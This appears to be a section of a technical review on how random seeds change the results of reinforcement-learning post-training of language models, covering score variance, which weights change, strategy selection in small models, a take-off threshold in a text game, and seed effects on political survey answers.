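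Training runs that begin from the same base model start with the same weights, so the seed can only affect what happens afterwards. It sets the order of the training problems and influences which answers the model samples and is rewarded for. If the developers use LoRA, the seed also sets the starting values of the added weights. The cascade that Nagarajan and colleagues described can still occur, because the model learns from answers it generated itself.

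### Differences in score

Scores can differ by several points between runs. Applying the power calculation to the numbers of runs given in *What Broke & Why* implies a standard deviation of about five points, close to the 4.4 points across Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three supervised runs. The models and tests were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised training, but it gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning is much noisier.

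Some gaps between runs may be temporary. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that the performance of models trained with GRPO often collapsed briefly and recovered by the end of training. If two runs collapse at different times, comparing them at the same step can make one look much worse than it will be later.

### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had changed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The main reason seems to be that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on answers it was already likely to give. When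 supervised fine-tuning used such answers, it also changed few weights.

To test the effect of the seed, Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the two sets were unrelated. Another 29% of all the weights changed in only one run.

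Both runs appear to have used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, raising the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. The model doesn't generate its own training answers, so different early answers can't lead to different training data. Two runs of PPO or GRPO, which do train on the model's own answers, might therefore overlap less. However, Mukherjee and colleagues also found overlap between a DPO run and a run of PRIME, which trains on the model's own answers too. Those two runs used different data and seeds, but their overlap was about 2.6 times what chance would produce.

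Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) found evidence in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* that, despite this overlap, training does not have to change one special set of weights in each base model. They chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest, and trained the model with GRPO on mathematics or on sorting names alphabetically. They repeated this with 20 random subsets, any two of which shared only about 1% of their weights. They report that all 20 runs succeeded and that "nearly all" did at least as well as training the full model, so a few probably fell slightly short.

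The two results are compatible. The overlap shows which weights training tends to change when it can change any of them, but training may not need to change those particular weights. Similarly, one can raise the sum of a million numbers by 1 by changing any of them. Adewuyi and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their result. They estimate that, in one model with 490 million weights, only about 44 directions of change had much effect on the model's behaviour in the sorting task. Each direction involves a great many weights, so many different subsets can produce nearly the same change in behaviour.

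Rounding could also explain some of the overlap. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format with coarser steps for larger numbers, so a small update to a large weight can be lost to rounding. Both runs start with the same weights, so they may leave many of the same large weights unchanged.

Neither study shows whether a new seed leads to a different strategy. Mukherjee and colleagues would count a weight as overlap even if two runs moved it in opposite directions. Adewuyi and colleagues varied the subset of weights but kept the training seed fixed, and they compared only scores. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and training collapsed more often with random subsets than with the full set.

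### One format wins

Evidence about strategies comes from models whose entire pretraining data is known. Zhao and colleagues pretrained small language models on mixtures of mathematical text that included up to three collections of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code, with a recognizable style in each collection, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer, whatever its format.

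A model that mixed the formats before reinforcement learning used almost only one afterwards. For example, a model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three collections switched almost completely to the TinyGSM format during its first pass through the problems. A small lead can grow in this way even when two outcomes are equally rewarded, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation.

The winning format depended on the pretraining mixture, but it was not always the most common one. One mixture contained TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. The resulting model initially gave 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues included OpenMathInstruct1 eight times instead, the starting proportions were similar, but OpenMathInstruct1 won, even though the model's TinyGSM answers were more accurate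 at the start. The final model was worse than the one trained on the first mixture. In most of the experiments, the more accurate format won.

Model size also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on all three collections, it ended up answering in ordinary language, which had been its least common format. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in another format.

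These comparisons are between mixtures, sizes and algorithms, not seeds. They show that the base model strongly influences which format wins, but not that every run from one base model would end with the same format. Somewhere between four and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the two code formats must be almost evenly matched. Runs with different seeds might split between the formats there, as Qin and colleagues' language models did between two grammatical rules that were nearly tied.

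### Strategies the base model didn't have

Reinforcement learning can also build strategies that the base model almost never uses. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on an invented language in which short strings of letters can be replaced by single letters. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model saw these rules applied one at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter within a length limit that was often too short for applying the rules one at a time.

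The model learned to combine steps, for example by going directly from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest groups of test problems, the base model had found no solution in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. This still depended on the base model having seen reductions in long chains during pretraining. A base model that had seen about as many reductions, but fewer of them in chains, developed the shortcuts to a lesser extent.

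If a run has to discover its shortcuts, two runs from the same base model could discover different ones. Most of the combined steps the model used at the end of training had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so an early difference between runs could last. Abdulsalam and colleagues report averages over three seeds, which show when the shortcuts appeared but not whether the three runs found the same ones.

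### A key, a hammer and a locked chest

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied why some runs learn a new strategy and others don't. Their models play a text game in which the exit from a room is blocked, for example by a locked chest. A key and a hammer lie beside the chest. With a normal chest, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. The game gives the same message, "nothing", whenever a tool fails, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

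After k failures of the key, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the lock has changed:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

This is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is the better choice when π is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

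The researchers generated all the pretraining data themselves, with 9 million games for each base model. At first, the recorded player switched tools with exactly the probability π(k). The game had nine rules for testing, like the one about the chest, and 30 others, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool. A model with 10.7 million parameters learned to imitate the player closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO then lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%. Training on prediction and training on reward differed in the same way at the mouse's fork.

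They then made timely switching rare in new data. Most games came from a player who used the key four times before trying the hammer, which was too late to help in the later training. After two failures, the recorded players switched in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 decisions, depending on the version of the data. They trained ten base models on each of the seven versions and put every base model through GRPO three times with different settings, for a total of 210 runs.

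Of these 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 learned to switch for some. A run counted as having learned a rule if its probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points. The successful runs had learned a general strategy of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In one of them, the model never tried the other tool for one rule during GRPO, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

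When switching was very rare, GRPO made it even rarer. Using the key usually worked, so it continued to be rewarded, and the already low probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

### Counting successful groups

Whether a run took off, meaning it learned more than half of the rules, depended mainly on one number. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and in this version an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For the model to learn to switch, at least one attempt in a group has to switch in time and win.

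Suppose a single attempt at problem i has probability qᵢ of doing this, each group contains N attempts, and each problem comes up r times. The expected number of successful groups in the whole run is

D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ),

where the sum runs over all the problems. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated D from the base model before GRPO started. They then fitted a curve to the outcomes of 400 runs:

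P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D)).

| Expected successful groups | Probability of take-off |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 35 | about 50% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 80 | 90% |

This explains why larger groups worked worse with the same total number of attempts. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. Suppose an attempt at a chest with a changed lock has a 5% chance of switching in time and winning. In groups of 4, the model trains on 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with changed locks. About 18.5% of those 1,280 groups contain a winning switch, which gives about 237 successful groups. In groups of 256, the model trains on only 400 problems, about 20 of them with changed locks. Nearly all of those groups succeed, but that gives only about 20 successful groups.

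In the actual experiment, with the most frequent switching, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When each of the 400 problems came up eight times, all 10 runs took off.

An action can also be too rare for one training budget but not for another. When only 1 of 232 decisions in the data was a timely switch, no run took off with the standard budget. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs took off, close to the 15.1 that the curve had predicted.

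Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated some of these tests with twelve changes to the training, including other learning rates and model sizes. The number of successful groups remained a better predictor than the number of attempts or of different problems. Runs needed two to three times as many successful groups with lower learning rates, and about 50% more with a strong KL penalty. In theory, such a penalty leaves a single optimal policy, but a run still needed enough successes to reach it.

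### Where luck decides

Almost no run learned to switch when the expected number of successful groups was far below 35, and almost every run did when it was far above. Near 35, two runs with the same settings could easily end with opposite strategies. The same base model sometimes learned to switch with one group size but not with another, in no obvious pattern.

However, each of the ten seeds at a given setting had its own base model, pretrained on its own set of games, so the runs differed in more than chance during GRPO. The count accounts for how often each base model switched successfully, but the base models may have differed in other ways. Training several GRPO seeds from a single base model near the threshold would show how much of the split comes from reinforcement learning alone.

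Some differences between runs were also only differences in timing. When the researchers continued 30 runs that hadn't taken off, 21 later did. Restarting from the base model was less effective because it discarded the progress a run had already made. When a single attempt used the whole budget, 9 of 10 seeds took off, compared with only 3 of 10 that took off even once when the same budget was split into eight restarts.

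The runs differ in strategy, since the model was still trying to get out of the room in every run. This difference would also be easy to miss in the scores, because the hammer helps only when the lock has changed, which happens in 5% of games. A model that never uses the hammer can therefore score at most 5 percentage points below the best possible.

The figure of 35 applies only to this game and this way of training. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the researchers didn't test PPO. They also tried the game with OLMo-3-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, but even its final version won only 60% of normal games, which was too unreliable for reinforcement learning. It failed mostly because its replies weren't valid actions. The threshold is therefore still only a plausible prediction for larger models.

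### Political opinions after five kinds of training

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the seed across several training methods, using base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 200 survey questions to which most US Democrats gave one answer and most US Republicans another, and trained the models on reworded versions of some of them. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

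Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Liu and colleagues measured the models' opinions by calculating the share of answers matching the Democrats' majority among those that matched either party's majority. They trained every combination with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the initial LoRA weights and the answers sampled in GRPO.

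The table shows the typical standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points. Each figure is the root mean square of the standard deviations at the eleven data mixtures.

| Training after pretraining | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
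| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding GRPO to supervised fine-tuning roughly doubled the spread in Qwen and nearly tripled it in OLMo, but reduced it in Llama. Adding DPO instead of GRPO reduced the spread in all three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO can increase the spread because the model samples its own answers, so different seeds lead to different answers and rewards. That fits the cascade explanation, but it doesn't explain why GRPO reduced the spread in Llama.

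The eleven mixtures make these figures look more reliable than they are. Within one seed, all eleven GRPO runs started from the same supervised model, so an unusual one could have affected them all. The comparison between methods is therefore based on little more than three independent runs for each base model.

The averages could also hide a large effect at some mixtures. A typical spread of 6.4 points could mean about 6 points at every mixture, or 21 points at one mixture and none at the other ten (6.4 × √11 ≈ 21). A large spread at one mixture is most likely near an even mixture, where a small difference could move a model towards either party.

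Even so, the seed usually mattered far less than the data. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 99% as the data changed from all Republican to all Democratic. With all three seeds, models also generally exaggerated whatever imbalance was in the data.

A difference that arises early in training, whether from the data or by chance, could survive some kinds of later training. Liu and colleagues took eleven versions of Llama with different political leanings and trained them further on evenly mixed data. More supervised fine-tuning removed most of the leaning, whereas DPO left each version close to its original leaning.

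These results concern answers to multiple-choice questions whose content was in the training data. A model that chooses the Democratic answer in a survey might not pursue any political aim in other tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether the seed changes a model's goals.

### What three runs can miss

Studies with three to five runs can't reveal rare outcomes, and they can miss common ones too. The table uses the same calculation as for the CoinRun agents. It shows the largest share of runs that could behave differently while a study of that size still had a 5% chance of including none of them.

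| Runs, all behaving alike | Share that could still behave differently |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

If a researcher trained three models on the game with the chest, at a setting where half of all runs take off, all three would have the same outcome a quarter of the time. The researcher would then conclude either that the method works or that it doesn't. Three runs would include an outlier as rare as the one maze agent in 512 only about 0.6% of the time.

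The objection is weaker for findings about typical runs. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the political mixture of the data mattered far more than the seed, and its effect was large enough that three seeds are enough to show this. But three seeds can't rule out that some other seed would give a model with unusual opinions. A study would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs.

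Few researchers could afford 59 runs of a large model, but they could choose more carefully which settings to spend their runs on. Counting successful groups requires only the base model, so it can indicate before training which settings are close to a threshold. Extra seeds would be most informative at those settings, provided the researchers report what each run learned and not only the average.
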